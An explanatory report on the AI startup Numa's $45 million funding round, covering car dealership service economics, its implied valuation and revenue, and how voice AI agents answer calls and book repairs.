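# Numa's $45 million funding round and its AI agents for car dealerships

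## What did Numa announce, and how does a car dealership work?

Numa is a California company that sells AI agents to car dealerships. The agents answer calls and texts, book repairs and handle enquiries from prospective buyers. On 16 November 2026 Numa announced a $45 million Series C, the third main round of venture funding after seed money. Blue Cloud Ventures led the round at a valuation of $500 million, according to an unnamed source cited by Grigera Naón (2026) in *AI startup Numa raises $45 million to help car dealerships leave the paperwork behind*. Numa says that more than 1,500 dealerships in the United States and Canada use its software. Its chief executive, Tasso Roumeliotis, said the money would pay for more engineers, as Popa (2026) reported in *Numa raises $45M to put AI agents to work in car dealerships*.

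### What a dealership sells, and where its profit comes from

A franchised dealership is an independent business that sells a carmaker's new vehicles under a franchise agreement. It also sells used vehicles of any brand, repairs cars, sells parts and earns commission by arranging loans and selling products such as extended service contracts. The National Automobile Dealers Association's *2025 Annual Financial Profile of America's Franchised New-Car Dealerships* counts 16,990 franchised stores in the United States, with an average of 65 employees and $76.6 million in sales each. Although large chains have grown, 90.5% of owners run five stores or fewer, so a software supplier has to sell to thousands of separate buyers. Numa's 1,500 customers would equal about 9% of US franchised stores if all were American, but some are Canadian.

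Dealers divide the business into variable operations, which covers the sale of new and used vehicles and the financing and insurance products that go with them, and fixed operations, which covers service, repair and parts. According to NADA, service and parts made up 13.3% of dealerships' sales in 2025. Their share of gross profit, which is what remains of sales after the direct cost of the cars, parts and labour, is much larger. AutoNation, one of the largest listed dealer groups, publishes figures for each department, and the shares below are derived from its *2025 Annual Report* and full-year results.

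| AutoNation department, 2025 | Share of revenue | Share of gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicles | 49% | 13% | 5% |
| Used vehicles | 28% | 9% | 6% |
| Parts and service | 18% | 48% | 49% |
| Finance and insurance | 5% | 30% | 100% |

The finance margin is 100% because the income is almost all commission, with no goods to buy first. Although AutoNation is a large group with many luxury franchises, it gets about half of its gross profit from fixed operations, much like the average dealership. CDG News (2026) reported a benchmark from the advisory firm Presidio and the dealer consultancy NCM that put the average dealership's share at more than 52% in 2025.

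Dealers have relied more on parts and service since the pandemic. When cars were scarce, stores could charge high prices for them, and average pretax profit per dealership at the listed groups rose from $1.9 million in 2018 to $6.8 million in 2022. By 2025 it had fallen to about $3.9 million. Gross profit from parts and service rose from $3.3 million per dealership in 2020 to $5 million in 2025, according to an analysis by Kerrigan Advisors in CBT News' *Dealers turn to fixed ops as vehicle sales soften*. In the second quarter of 2026, however, fixed operations gross profit at the listed groups rose only 1.6% on a same-store basis, CDG News reported that August.

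Dealers also watch a ratio called fixed absorption, the share of a store's operating expenses that service and parts profits cover. At 100%, the store could pay those expenses without selling any cars. The national average in August 2025 was 63.9%, up from 61% a year earlier, according to NADA figures in CBT News.

Only franchised dealerships can perform recall repairs and other warranty work, for which the carmaker pays, but any repair shop can do the work that customers pay for themselves. According to NADA, customer-paid mechanical repairs brought in $55.7 billion in labour and parts in 2025, against $32.1 billion for warranty work. Independent chains such as Jiffy Lube and Meineke compete for customer-paid work, so a driver who cannot get through to the dealership can go to one of them instead. *Your next oil change is becoming a bigger part of car dealers' business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,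 2026) cites a report by the consulting firm Ducker Carlisle in which 42% of Americans named one of these chains as their main service provider in 2025, up from 20% in 2020.

### From the first phone call to the paid bill

Suppose a driver hears the brakes grinding and phones the dealership. At many stores the call goes to the business development center (BDC), an in-house or outsourced team that handles calls and messages and books appointments. At others, a receptionist or service advisor answers. Whoever answers finds the customer's record, asks what is wrong with the car and opens the scheduler, a calendar that shows how much work the repair shop can take on each day. The scheduler may be part of the dealer management system (DMS) or a separate product that exchanges data with it. The DMS is the store's central software and holds its customer, repair, parts and accounting records. Numa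 lists DMS products from Reynolds and Reynolds, Tekion, PBS Systems and DealerBuilt among the systems its agents connect to.

On the day of the visit, the customer meets a service advisor, the employee who deals with customers about repairs. Most advisors spend the day moving between the counter, the phone and the workshop. The advisor notes the complaint and the mileage and opens a repair order in the DMS. This document stays with the car throughout the visit, and by the end it records the complaint, the cause, the work done, the parts used and the bill.

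A technician then inspects the car and records the cause of the noise and the repair it needs, often with photographs or a video. Tim Pohanka, who runs a dealership group in Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his stores provide a video with every car they service. In a study carried by the Manchester Times, dealers who use photos and videos cited a 53% increase in consumer trust, though that figure reflects the dealers' own impression and was not measured among their customers.

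The advisor turns the technician's findings into an estimate and contacts the customer for approval. Work usually stops until the customer replies, so an unanswered message ties up a repair bay as well as the car. Once the customer agrees, the parts department supplies the new brake pads, and the technician fits them and logs the labour. The advisor then closes the repair order, tells the customer that the car is ready and takes payment. If the warranty covers the repair, the dealership bills the carmaker instead, and someone has to fill in a claim. Roumeliotis described that paperwork to Grigera Naón as "a drudgery of a job that nobody wants to do".

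The service manager supervises the advisors and technicians, follows the day's workload in the DMS and steps in when a customer disputes a bill. A salesperson may also get involved if the driver decides that the car is no longer worth repairing. Salespeople use separate software, the customer relationship management system (CRM), to track prospective buyers, their enquiries and the follow-up calls they are due. A customer's remark to a service advisor about trading in the car helps the sales department only if somebody enters it in the CRM. Pohanka says that people who already have their cars serviced at a dealership are more likely to buy their next one there.

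### Where calls and messages get lost

According to NADA, the average US dealership wrote 16,252 repair orders in 2025, or about 310 a week. Some of these were for work on the dealership's own used cars, so there was no customer to call. Each of the others can involve several conversations: one to book the work, one to approve the estimate, one or more to ask about progress and one to arrange pickup.

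These conversations bunch together early in the morning. Drivers like to drop off their cars before work, so the queue at the counter is longest then, and other drivers are phoning for appointments at the same time. An advisor with a customer at the desk has to let the phone ring or make the customer wait. Both choices are reasonable, but either may lose the store some business.

After the service desk closes in the evening, a caller reaches voicemail. A BDC employee returns the call during the next morning's rush, by which time the driver may already have booked elsewhere.

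When customers call to ask whether their car is ready, somebody usually answers, but that employee often doesn't know. The answer may be in the repair order, if the technician has updated it, or only the technician may know. So the employee takes a message, and the advisor walks to the workshop to find out. If the advisor forgets to call back, the customer phones again, so one question can take two or three calls.

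Numa's founders came across this by accident. They started in 2017 with a tool that let small businesses of any kind answer texts sent to their landline numbers. Grigera Naón says they found that dealership employees were juggling calls, paperwork and manual follow-ups while customers waited. It is harder to establish how much money dealerships lose this way. According to NADA, the average customer-paid repair order brings in $494 in service and parts sales, and Numa has claimed that its agents recovered more than $1 billion in repair revenue. But a missed call doesn't always lose a sale, because some callers try again and others only wanted the opening hours.

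Customers of AutoNation, one of the biggest dealership groups, can already arrange service appointments, receive updates on the repair and pay for it online. Mir Arif, the managing partner of Blue Cloud Ventures, who has just invested in Numa, told Grigera Naón that all dealerships still work with "legacy software or literally pen and paper", but that description does not fit the biggest groups. Online booking replaces some phone calls, but it helps less when a driver cannot name the fault or wants to talk to someone before handing over the car.

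### Why dealerships care about the customer survey

Slow replies can also cost a dealership money through the carmaker's customer surveys. After a purchase or a service visit, the carmaker typically surveys the customer on matters such as whether the appointment was easy to get, whether the staff kept the customer informed and whether the repair solved the problem. The answers feed into a customer satisfaction index (CSI), a score the carmaker uses to compare its dealerships. The details differ by brand, but carmakers often tie bonus payments to the score, so a dealership can lose money even after a perfect repair if nobody calls the owner back.

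The survey also comes late. By the time a manager reads a bad response, the customer has gone home and the score already counts against the store. Alongside call answering, Numa sells a feature that flags conversations that suggest a customer is unhappy. The feature is appealing because a manager can step in while the car is still in the building.

### What makes software an AI agent

Dealerships have used machines to handle calls for decades, but AI agents are new. An AI agent here means software built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as looking up a customer in the DMS or writing an appointment into the scheduler. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to interpret and produce ordinary language.

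To see the difference, suppose the driver with the noisy brakes says, "There's a grinding noise when I stop, and I can only come in on Thursday after ten."

- A phone menu offers a fixed set of choices, such as pressing 2 for service. It passes the driver to the service department's line, which then rings until a person answers. The menu sorts calls and resolves very few of them.
- A scripted chatbot matches words or button presses to replies that its developers wrote beforehand. It might recognise "brakes" and send a link to the booking page or ask for a phone number. If the driver says something that the script does not cover, the chatbot repeats itself or gives up.
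- An AI agent can take the whole sentence as it stands, work out that the driver needs a brake inspection and has a limited time free, check the scheduler for Thursday, offer 10:30 and enter the booking once the driver agrees. If the driver then asks for a loan car, it can deal with that too, provided it has access to the information.

These categories overlap in practice. Some phone menus recognize speech, and a scripted chatbot can write to a scheduler if its developers have built the connection. But developers set every path through a menu or script in advance, while an agent's model chooses each step during the conversation, within limits the developers set. An agent can therefore handle requests its developers didn't foresee, but it can also make unexpected mistakes, such as quoting a price that does not exist.

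Grigera Naón says Numa's agents check the store's inventory down to a car's trim and features, get updates on repairs, and log sales leads with a transcript of the conversation. Each task depends on a connection to the dealership's own software, because without one even a fluent agent can do little more than take a message.

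## How did Numa reach a $500 million valuation, and what does it assume?

### From phone tracking to landline texts

Numa's founders had already built and sold one company together, Location Labs, which Tasso Roumeliotis ran. It began in 2002 as WaveMarket. According to Parks Associates' *The Location Labs AVG Marriage*, the company started by licensing cell-tower location data from mobile operators and passing it on to app developers. Like Numa today, it depended on information held in other companies' systems.

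The security software company AVG then bought Location Labs. Grigera Naón dates the sale to 2015, but AVG reported in its accounts that the deal closed on 15 October 2014, and VentureBeat's *NumberAI raises $10.5 million to add texting intelligence to business landlines* also gives 2014. SecurityWeek's *AVG to Acquire Mobile Security Firm Location Labs* gave the announced terms as $140 million up front and up to $80 million more if the business met targets, which adds up to VentureBeat's figure of $220 million. AVG eventually recorded a purchase price of $182 million, plus a $39 million obligation to buy back shares held by Location Labs employees.

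After the sale, Roumeliotis joined the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson (DFJ) as an entrepreneur-in-residence, a post that gives founders a base while they look for their next company. While he was there, former colleagues from Location Labs proposed starting another business, which became Number AI. Roumeliotis founded it with Joel Grossman and Andy Ruff, and Grigera Naón also names Steven Ginn as a co-founder. She and VentureBeat give the founding year as 2017, but Global Venturing's *NumberAI calls in Gradient for series A* (2019) gives 2016. DFJ incubated the company, and FinSMEs' *NumberAI Raises $1.6m in Seed Funding* reported its first outside funding.

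Number AI's landline texting tool, already called Numa, sent customers' messages to an online inbox, where staff could reply from a computer or phone. The software answered common questions about opening hours automatically and could take food orders. It also learned from employees' replies and prompted the owner for updates, such as whether the hours would change at Halloween. Concord CrossFit, a gym, was an early customer.

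SiliconANGLE's *Numa raises $32M to develop AI tools for car dealerships* (2024) reports that the company dropped its other markets and renamed itself after its product when it saw how much trouble dealerships had with calls and follow-ups, although its legal name was still NumberAI Inc. in 2024. The company gave up many small customers for a few large ones. A franchised dealership has tens of millions of dollars in yearly sales, so it can afford a much bigger software bill than a gym can.

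### Who put in the money

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2017 | $1.6 million | DFJ | None |
| Series A | January 2019 | $10.5 million | Costanoa Ventures | DFJ, Gradient Ventures |
| Series B | October 2024 | $32 million | Touring Capital, Mitsui | Costanoa, Threshold Ventures, Gradient |
| Series C | November 2026 | $45 million | Blue Cloud Ventures | Threshold, Costanoa, Touring, Gradient, Mitsui, Tokio Marine |

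Gradient is Google's fund for AI companies, and Threshold is the new name of DFJ's early-stage business. Mitsui, a Japanese conglomerate, earns $1.2 billion a year from cars and transport, according to Auto Remarketing's *Numa to use $32M funding boost to ‘power the AI-native dealership’*. It therefore has an interest in the industry as well as in the return on its investment. Tokio Marine, an insurer, is a new investor.

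Numa raised its Series B nearly six years after its Series A. By then it had about 600 dealerships as customers and was not yet profitable, but SiliconANGLE relayed a report that it was "just about cash-flow break-even", meaning that roughly as much money came in as went out. A company in that position raises money to grow faster rather than to survive.

All the Series B investors also invested in the Series C. That is a good sign because they have seen Numa's accounts, but it is weaker evidence about the price, since a high valuation also raises the value of the shares they already hold. Blue Cloud's decision to lead the round is stronger evidence on the price because it had no earlier stake.

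Numa's statements about its total funding are inconsistent. It reported $48 million in January 2025, $55 million in April (Numa, 2026) and $50 million in August, although a running total cannot fall. Both Grigera Naón and Popa report $96 million after the Series C, which implies $51 million before it, so the April figure is probably wrong. The four rounds in the table add up to only $89.1 million, and smaller investments that Numa never announced could account for the other $7 million. These discrepancies don't change the valuation much, but the growth figures come from the same press releases and may also be wrong.

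### What the price implies about revenue

Numa disclosed neither its valuation nor its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions. The $500 million figure comes from Grigera Naón's unnamed source. It is a post-money valuation, so it includes the cash investors had just put in. If all $45 million bought new shares, Numa was worth $455 million beforehand and sold 9% of itself. If some of the money bought shares from founders or employees instead, Numa has less to spend on engineers.

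A 9% stake is ordinary for a round of this kind. Numeral, a sales tax automation startup, sold 10% when it raised $35 million at a $350 million valuation in September 2025, according to Sacra's *Numeral*. Such a valuation takes the price that a few investors paid for the newest shares and applies it to every share in the company. Venture investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, so the older shares are generally worth less than that price.

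A $500 million valuation works out to about $333,000 for each of the 1,500 dealerships. No dealership pays anything close to that in a year, so the valuation assumes that dealerships will keep paying for many years and that Numa will gain more customers. Investors usually express a valuation as a multiple of annual recurring revenue (ARR). Numa's ARR is not public, so the table shows what it would be at three illustrative multiples.

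| Valuation as a multiple of ARR | Implied ARR | Implied monthly bill per dealership |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $100 million | $5,600 |
| 10 times | $50 million | $2,800 |
| 25 times | $20 million | $1,100 |

It is hard to say which row is closest, because private AI companies seldom publish both their valuation and their revenue. Numeral's valuation rose from $100 million to $350 million in six months, which shows how fast investors can reprice an AI software company but not what multiple of revenue they paid. The founders' previous company, Location Labs, provides one multiple from an earlier period. According to AVG's accounts, it brought in $9.4 million of revenue in the eleven weeks after AVG bought it, or about $44 million a year. AVG therefore paid four times revenue, or five times if the employees' shares are included. Location Labs was twelve years old at the time, and investors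 pay more for a business that is growing quickly.

Numa's payroll is another check on its revenue. The company has about 160 employees in the San Francisco Bay Area, Kansas City and Montreal, according to Grigera Naón. If each costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is a guess, the total is $24 million. An ARR of $20 million would not cover that, let alone the cost of running the language models. Numa could be operating at a loss, as many startups do after raising money, but that would be a big change from 2024, when it was breaking even. An ARR of $50 million would cover the payroll and leave about $26 million for other costs.

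### How Numa charges

Numa lists no prices on its home page, so the monthly bills above can only be checked against indirect evidence. DealerAI, a Canadian rival, charges C$599 a month per dealership for a website chatbot and sells telephone coverage separately, according to its *Pricing* page. Numa's product covers calls as well as messages and connects to more of the dealership's systems, so a monthly bill of $1,100 would not be surprising.

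Numa claims on a sales page, *One system runs the GM store*, that it saves each dealership $11,000 per month. That figure is a rough ceiling on what the company could charge for cost savings alone. A monthly bill of $2,800 would take about a quarter of it. General Motors also lets its dealers put money from one of its support programmes towards Numa, which reduces what they pay themselves.

At $494 per customer-paid repair order and AutoNation's 49% margin, each visit yields about $240 in gross profit. A dealership would then need 12 extra repair visits a month to cover a monthly bill of $2,800, or five to cover $1,100. The average store writes more than 1,300 repair orders a month, so even 12 visits is less than 1% of its volume. But the extra visits must come from customers who would not have called back anyway.

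In January 2025 Numa introduced two add-on agents for its main platform. The Call Intelligence Agent, which records and scores employees' phone calls, costs a fixed monthly fee per user. For the Appointment Agent, dealers pay only for appointments "fully booked by AI". Numa called this the first pay-for-performance AI in the car industry but did not announce the price per appointment. Charging by result has since spread in other kinds of customer service software, and Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* predicts that it will become the default there.

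Numa's pricing appeals to dealers because the company bears part of the risk. If the agent cannot understand callers or loses its connection to the scheduler, it books no appointments and the dealer owes nothing for it. Numa also has a direct reason to improve the agent, because the company earns nothing from a call that an employee has to finish.

But the same rule gives Numa a reason to keep callers with the agent when a person would serve them better. Numa earns the same for booking an oil change as for booking a new transmission, and nothing for telling a driver that the car is ready. It also earns money on bookings the store would have got without the agent. A dealer who signs such a contract should check who decides what "fully booked" means, and whether the store pays when a customer cancels or doesn't show up.

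Charging per appointment also makes ARR harder to interpret. A subscription has a known yearly value, but income from bookings rises and falls with the number of calls. Companies that charge this way often calculate ARR by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so a busy month can inflate the figure.

### Did revenue triple once or several times?

Numa has published growth rates and customer counts but not its revenue. SiliconANGLE took the October 2024 customer count below from a TechCrunch report, and the later counts come from Numa.

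| Date | Dealerships | Growth claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 600 | Revenue up 2,248% in three years |
| January 2025 | 700+ | Same three-year figure |
| April 2026 | 1,300+ | Revenue up 200% in a year |
| August 2026 | 1,300+ | ARR tripled over the last year |
| November 2026 | 1,500+ | ARR tripled this year |

The 2,248% figure comes from the 2024 Inc. 5000, a ranking of fast-growing private American companies, where Numa placed 168th. It means that revenue grew about 23-fold over three years, nearly tripling each year. Growth on that scale is easier from a small base, and a company that went from $200,000 to $4.7 million would report the same percentage. Numa still cited 168th place in April 2026, but by August it cited 443rd. A lower rank is normal as a company gets bigger, and it suggests that growth has slowed relative to other companies on the list.

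A 200% increase is a tripling, so all three claims from 2026 describe the same rate of growth. But the claims mix revenue, which is what Numa earned over a past period, with ARR, which is what current customers would pay over a year. The periods also overlap, since "the last year" in August includes several of the months that the April claim covered, and "this year" in November includes most of the months between April and August.

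The August claim looks like a repeat of the one in April, because Numa made it in the same sentence in which it said it had "recently surpassed 1,300" dealerships, a milestone it had already announced in April. The November claim could be new. If revenue tripled during 2025 and ARR tripled again between January and November 2026, Numa would have grown about ninefold in less than two years. Its dealership count only doubled over that time, from about 700 to 1,500, so the average store would now have to pay more than four times as much as it did at the start of 2025. This is possible if the early customers paid very little, but Numa has published nothing to show that they did. Until it does, it is safer to assume that all three announcements refer to the same year of tripling.

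Even if ARR tripled only once, most of the growth came from larger bills rather than new customers. If the number of dealerships rose steadily between January 2025 and April 2026, Numa had about 1,100 in November 2025. An increase from 1,100 to 1,500 is 36%, so the average dealership would have to pay 2.2 times as much for ARR to triple over the same twelve months. Some dealerships do seem to be buying more. On Numa's page for GM dealers, one Buick and GMC group says it started with follow-up texts and is now adding the parts and sales departments.

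Acquisitions may have contributed as well. *Numa acquires fixed-ops software company* (Overby, 2026) reports that Numa bought Ficus, which makes sales software, in April and SocketTime, a service-software company, in August. Any subscriptions that came with them would raise Numa's ARR, and some of the 200 dealerships Numa added between late August and November may already have been SocketTime customers. The totals also don't show how many dealerships have left. A store that cancels after a year is worth far less than $333,000, so the renewal rate matters as much to the valuation as the number of customers who sign up.

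### How much bigger Numa has to get

Suppose Blue Cloud hopes to triple its money over the next five years, a plausible aim for an investor at this stage. Ignoring any new shares Numa issues, the company would have to be worth $1.5 billion. If buyers then paid ten times ARR, Numa would need $150 million in ARR.

At $2,800 a month per store, that takes 4,500 dealerships, three times as many as Numa has now and about a quarter of all franchised stores in the United States. At $1,100 a month, it takes more than 11,000, or two-thirds of the American total, and few software suppliers reach that share of any market. Newly funded competitors, including STELLA Automotive AI and VINCUE, will pursue the same stores. Zulovich (2026) reported STELLA's $22.1 million round in August in *STELLA Automotive AI gains $22.1M in Series B financing*, and VINCUE (2026) announced $93 million the day after Numa's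 round.

If Numa charges close to the lower figure, it cannot justify the valuation by answering service calls alone. It has to sell each dealership more products, which helps explain why it moved into vehicle sales this year.

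## How does an AI agent answer a service call and book a repair?

Numa splits the work of answering the phone among several products. Operator answers calls to the store's main line, finds out what each caller needs and connects them to the right person. The Appointment Agent books service visits. Both use the same speech software, Voice AI, and staff follow the calls and messages in a shared Smart Inbox. Numa has described what these products do but has published little about how it built them, so the best guide to how they work is research on voice agents and accounts from companies that have built similar ones.

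### From the phone line to a spoken reply

To send calls to the AI agent, most dealerships either forward their number or connect the agent through a SIP trunk, an internet link that carries phone calls, according to Hodges in *A 2026 Guide on Voice AI for Car Dealerships*, a post on Numa's site. They keep their existing phone system. Some stores forward only after-hours calls at first, which Schirmer calls a mistake in *Why Fixed Ops Teams Are Using AI Appointments for Service* because it leaves out the morning rush.

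Many agents then pass the call through a chain of programs called a cascade. Webex's *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations* describes the one Cisco uses in its own phone agent.

1. A voice activity detector separates speech from silence.
2. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text.
3. A language model takes that text, the store's instructions and the conversation so far, and chooses the next step. It can answer, ask a question or request a lookup.
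4. A speech synthesiser turns the answer into a voice.

Developers can measure and replace each part of a cascade, but each part adds delay, and converting speech to text loses the caller's tone. A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly, and the newest ones can also listen while they speak. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes one of these, GPT-Live, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT's voice mode. It passes harder questions and lookups to a separate text model and keeps the conversation going while that model works.

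In either design, the model can reach the dealership's records only through ordinary program code. It produces a structured request, such as one for Thursday's openings, and the code runs the query and returns the result. Engineers call the functions that handle these requests "tools". HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Loka Built a Natural, Low-Latency Voice Agent* (2026) describes a dealership agent from Loka, a company that builds AI software, with tools for searching inventory, booking appointments and looking up customers. All the dealerships using the agent share one set of instructions, and the software fills in the store's details on each call. Tools also make the agent safer, because the code can refuse to book a full slot even if the model has just offered it.

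Numa does not say which design it uses. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) mention speech recognition, speech-to-text and text-to-speech. That fits a cascade, but a company using a speech-to-speech model would still need speech-to-text to produce transcripts. Numa's *AI Voice Agents for Car Dealerships* says Operator uses "large language models trained for automotive contexts" and can take calls in Spanish. Numa could have trained a model from scratch, adapted a supplier's model or done both. The terms refer to "our AI model" and allow Numa to use customers' calls and messages to improve its AI features. Neither the terms nor Numa's *Privacy Policy* (2026) names a supplier of speech or language models. The terms also let Numa replace its AI tools without notice, provided the service doesn't get materially worse, so a dealer's agent may later run on a different model from the one the dealer tested.

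### Delays and interruptions

In ordinary conversation, the most common gap between speakers is less than 0.2 seconds. Voice agents take much longer. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recordings of one speaker to three agents that negotiate freight prices. The median wait from the end of the caller's sentence to the start of a real answer was 2.6 seconds for one cascade, 3.1 seconds for another and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live. The recordings did not travel over the phone network, which adds its own delay.

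Developers often quote lower figures. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports about 0.76 seconds to the first sound from a cascade in which each stage starts before the previous one has finished. That figure covers only the pipeline. A caller also waits for the software to decide that they have stopped talking and for the audio to travel in both directions. In the freight experiment, the two cascades logged delays 9% and 22% shorter than the caller's actual wait. Numa's claim to answer calls in under two seconds, which Shang repeats in *What Dealers Get Wrong About Numa*, appears to refer to how fast the agent picks up the phone, not how fast it replies.

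*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) explains that looking something up takes extra time because the language model has to run twice, once to choose a tool and again to put the tool's result into words. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that a lookup added about one second in all three agents they tested. Their main tool only checked a price against a few rules, so a query to a busy dealership system could take longer. A repair booking needs at least three such steps: finding the customer, checking the calendar and entering the appointment. Developers can make the wait less awkward by having the agent say something like "Let me check Thursday for you".

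Software also has trouble telling when a caller has finished speaking. Most systems use a small model called a turn detector. The agent talks over the caller if the detector triggers too early and seems slow if it triggers too late. A pause in the middle of a sentence, as in "It's a 2021... hang on... Equinox," can easily set it off. GPT-Live doesn't use a separate detector because its speech model listens all the time.

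Callers also say "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent is speaking to show that they are listening. In the freight experiment, the two cascades treated such an "ok" as acceptance and registered a deal in 5 of 30 calls, while GPT-Live never did. At a dealership, the same error would book a time the driver was still considering. To prevent it, the agent can repeat the day and time and wait for a clear yes before booking the appointment.

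### Names, licence plates and VINs

The agent has to book the repair under the right customer and car, but names and codes are among the details that speech software gets wrong most often. In the dictation tests in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), names made up only 183 of 10,776 words, so a system could misspell many of them and still have a low overall error rate. Every system tested did worse on names than on other words, and much of the gap came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running. Phone calls are also harder to transcribe because standard lines cut off the high frequencies that help listeners tell "f" from "s".

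*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how well speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI could take down exact details from simulated callers. The callers were unusually helpful, spelling accurately when asked and correcting any mistakes the agent read back. The table shows how often the agents got an item exactly right in all three test conditions: a normal call, a noisy one and one full of interruptions.

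| Detail | Exactly right in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes, including vehicle identification numbers (VINs) | 25% |

These agents decided when to ask for a spelling. When the researchers gave them a fixed procedure of spelling, reading back and confirming, the overall success rate rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, but each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer. However, *EVA-Bench* (2026) documents synthesisers that dropped or swapped characters when reading codes aloud, so a caller might "correct" a code that the agent had written down properly.

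Accents and background noise add to the problem. In the tests by Ray and Barres, each model's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower for the voice it handled worst than for the one it handled best, and no model did more checking for its worst voice. The voices were synthetic, so these gaps don't show how any group of real drivers would fare. *τ-Voice* (2026) also found that accents, noise and interruptions made agents complete fewer tasks, although *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that newer models are far more capable.

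The easiest way to avoid these errors is not to ask for the information. Shang says in *Numa Dealership Integrations* that Numa identifies callers before it answers, presumably by matching the incoming number to a customer in the DMS. The agent can then ask whether the call is about the 2021 Equinox instead of taking down a 17-character VIN. But the match fails if the driver calls from an office phone, and one household number may be linked to several cars. New customers have no record, so a text message after the call is a useful check for them. They can see a misspelled name or wrong date that they might have missed on the phone.

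### What the agent can read and write

Vendors often say their agent "integrates with" a DMS, which can mean several things. Hodges points out that reading a repair order, writing an appointment and keeping customer records in sync each require separate work. A store may have some of these connections and lack others.

| Connection | What the agent can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
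| Read customer records | Find the caller's car and past visits | The caller gives every detail again |
| Read repair orders | Report the latest status of a repair | An employee takes the call |
| Read live capacity | Offer a time the workshop can handle | The agent offers times from a fixed list, and some may be full |
| Write bookings | Put the appointment on the store's calendar | An employee enters it later |

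Before booking a repair, the agent has to check the store's capacity as well as its calendar. A brake inspection needs a suitable bay, a technician qualified for brake work and enough time, according to Hamilton's *How Automated Service Scheduling Systems actually Function at a Dealership*. Advisors can check in only so many customers at once, and some drivers need a loan car. If the agent ignores these limits, the store will have a crowded workshop and unhappy customers, Numa warns in *How AI Appointments for Auto Handles Scheduling Across Sales and Service*. Numa also concedes that schedulers built into a DMS can be more deeply integrated at stores with complicated service menus or capacity rules.

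Shang lists the main systems that Numa connects to and what each connection does.

| Type of system | Products | What Numa's connection does |
|---|---|---|
| DMS | CDK Drive, Reynolds and Reynolds, Tekion, Dealertrack, PBS Systems, DealerBuilt | Reads customer records and, in most cases, current visits or repair orders |
| Scheduler | Xtime, DealerFX, Tekion's scheduler, Numa's own | Checks openings and books appointments |
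| CRM | CDK's eLead, VinSolutions | Adds records of calls and conversations |

On this list, bookings go through the schedulers. Hamilton says Numa writes them directly to the DMS, but at a store with a separate scheduler, an appointment probably goes to the scheduler first and reaches the DMS through the scheduler's own connection. At Tekion stores, the scheduler and DMS are parts of one platform, and Numa (2026) announced in March that the Appointment Agent could book into Tekion's scheduler. Stores without a third-party scheduler can use Numa's.

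Numa says it covers 90% of the DMS market, but it does not explain whether that is a share of dealerships or of something else, or what a connection must do to count. Hamilton's list of the systems behind the figure includes Xtime, which is a scheduler rather than a DMS. The figure is best understood as the share of the market where Numa can connect to the DMS in some way, and the agent may not be able to complete every step of a booking at all of those stores. A dealer can check this by asking Numa to demonstrate a booking with the store's own DMS and scheduler. Numa also needs the software suppliers' permission to use some of these connections.

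Setup time depends partly on how much integration an agent needs. Numa's *Operator* page lists a setup time of two to three weeks for most dealerships but only days for Operator. The difference makes sense because an agent that mainly routes calls can do much of its job with a list of staff, departments and opening hours.

### When the record is out of date

Even with a perfect connection, the agent can only repeat what employees have entered. Suppose a technician finishes a brake repair at 2:00 p.m. and starts on the next car without updating the repair order. When the owner calls at 2:30, the software works correctly but tells the owner the car is waiting for parts, because the order still lists it that way. The owner makes other plans for the evening, although the car is ready.

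Unlike an advisor, the agent can't walk to the workshop to check a doubtful record, so Hodges advises dealers to check the quality of their DMS data before switching on a voice agent. Developers can also reduce the harm by having the agent mention when the order last changed, or pass the call to an advisor if the latest entry is several hours old.

Numa gives two accounts of how its AI handles calls about a car's repair status. On its home page, *The AI Operating System for Car Dealerships*, Numa says that Voice AI can tell a customer that the car is waiting on a part and will be ready on Thursday. But on another page it says that Operator sends these calls to the advisor, because "status lives with the advisor". The two pages may describe different products or settings, so dealers should ask which one they are buying. Shang quotes an unnamed dealer who says that three-quarters of calls between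 2 p.m. and 5 p.m. come from people asking where their car is. If the agent passes on all of those calls, advisors will be interrupted nearly as often as before, although callers will at least reach the right advisor first time.

### Handing the call to a person

In its answers on SourceForge, a software directory, Numa says its agent hands the call to a person when the caller sounds frustrated or asks for something outside its scope, such as help with a warranty dispute. Hodges adds trade-in negotiations, decisions about which repairs to approve, and complex questions about faults, such as a noise when the car turns left on cold mornings. Yet Schirmer's example of a routine booking is a truck that makes a sound when reversing.

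Both can be right, because an agent can book an inspection without diagnosing the fault. But a driver with grinding brakes may also ask whether the car is safe to drive until Thursday, and that question should go to a person. The store and Numa have to decide during setup which questions the agent passes to staff. An agent that transfers calls too readily saves the staff little work, but if it waits too long, callers get stuck with software that can't help them.

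According to Schirmer, the employee who takes over receives the customer's record, a summary of the call and a note of anything the agent has already done. Numa's guide to voice agents says the employee should also get the conversation history and relevant details from the repair order. The summary matters most because a busy advisor will have little time to read a transcript. It can repeat speech recognition errors, and Numa warns in its terms that transcripts may be inaccurate. Handovers are a weak point for dealership agents in general. Hamilton cites a 2025 study by the research firm Pied Piper in which calls that moved from AI to a person scored worse than calls handled entirely by either one.

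Numa says that if nobody picks up the transferred call, Operator returns to the caller instead of sending them to voicemail. The recording and transcript also appear in Smart Inbox at stores that have it.

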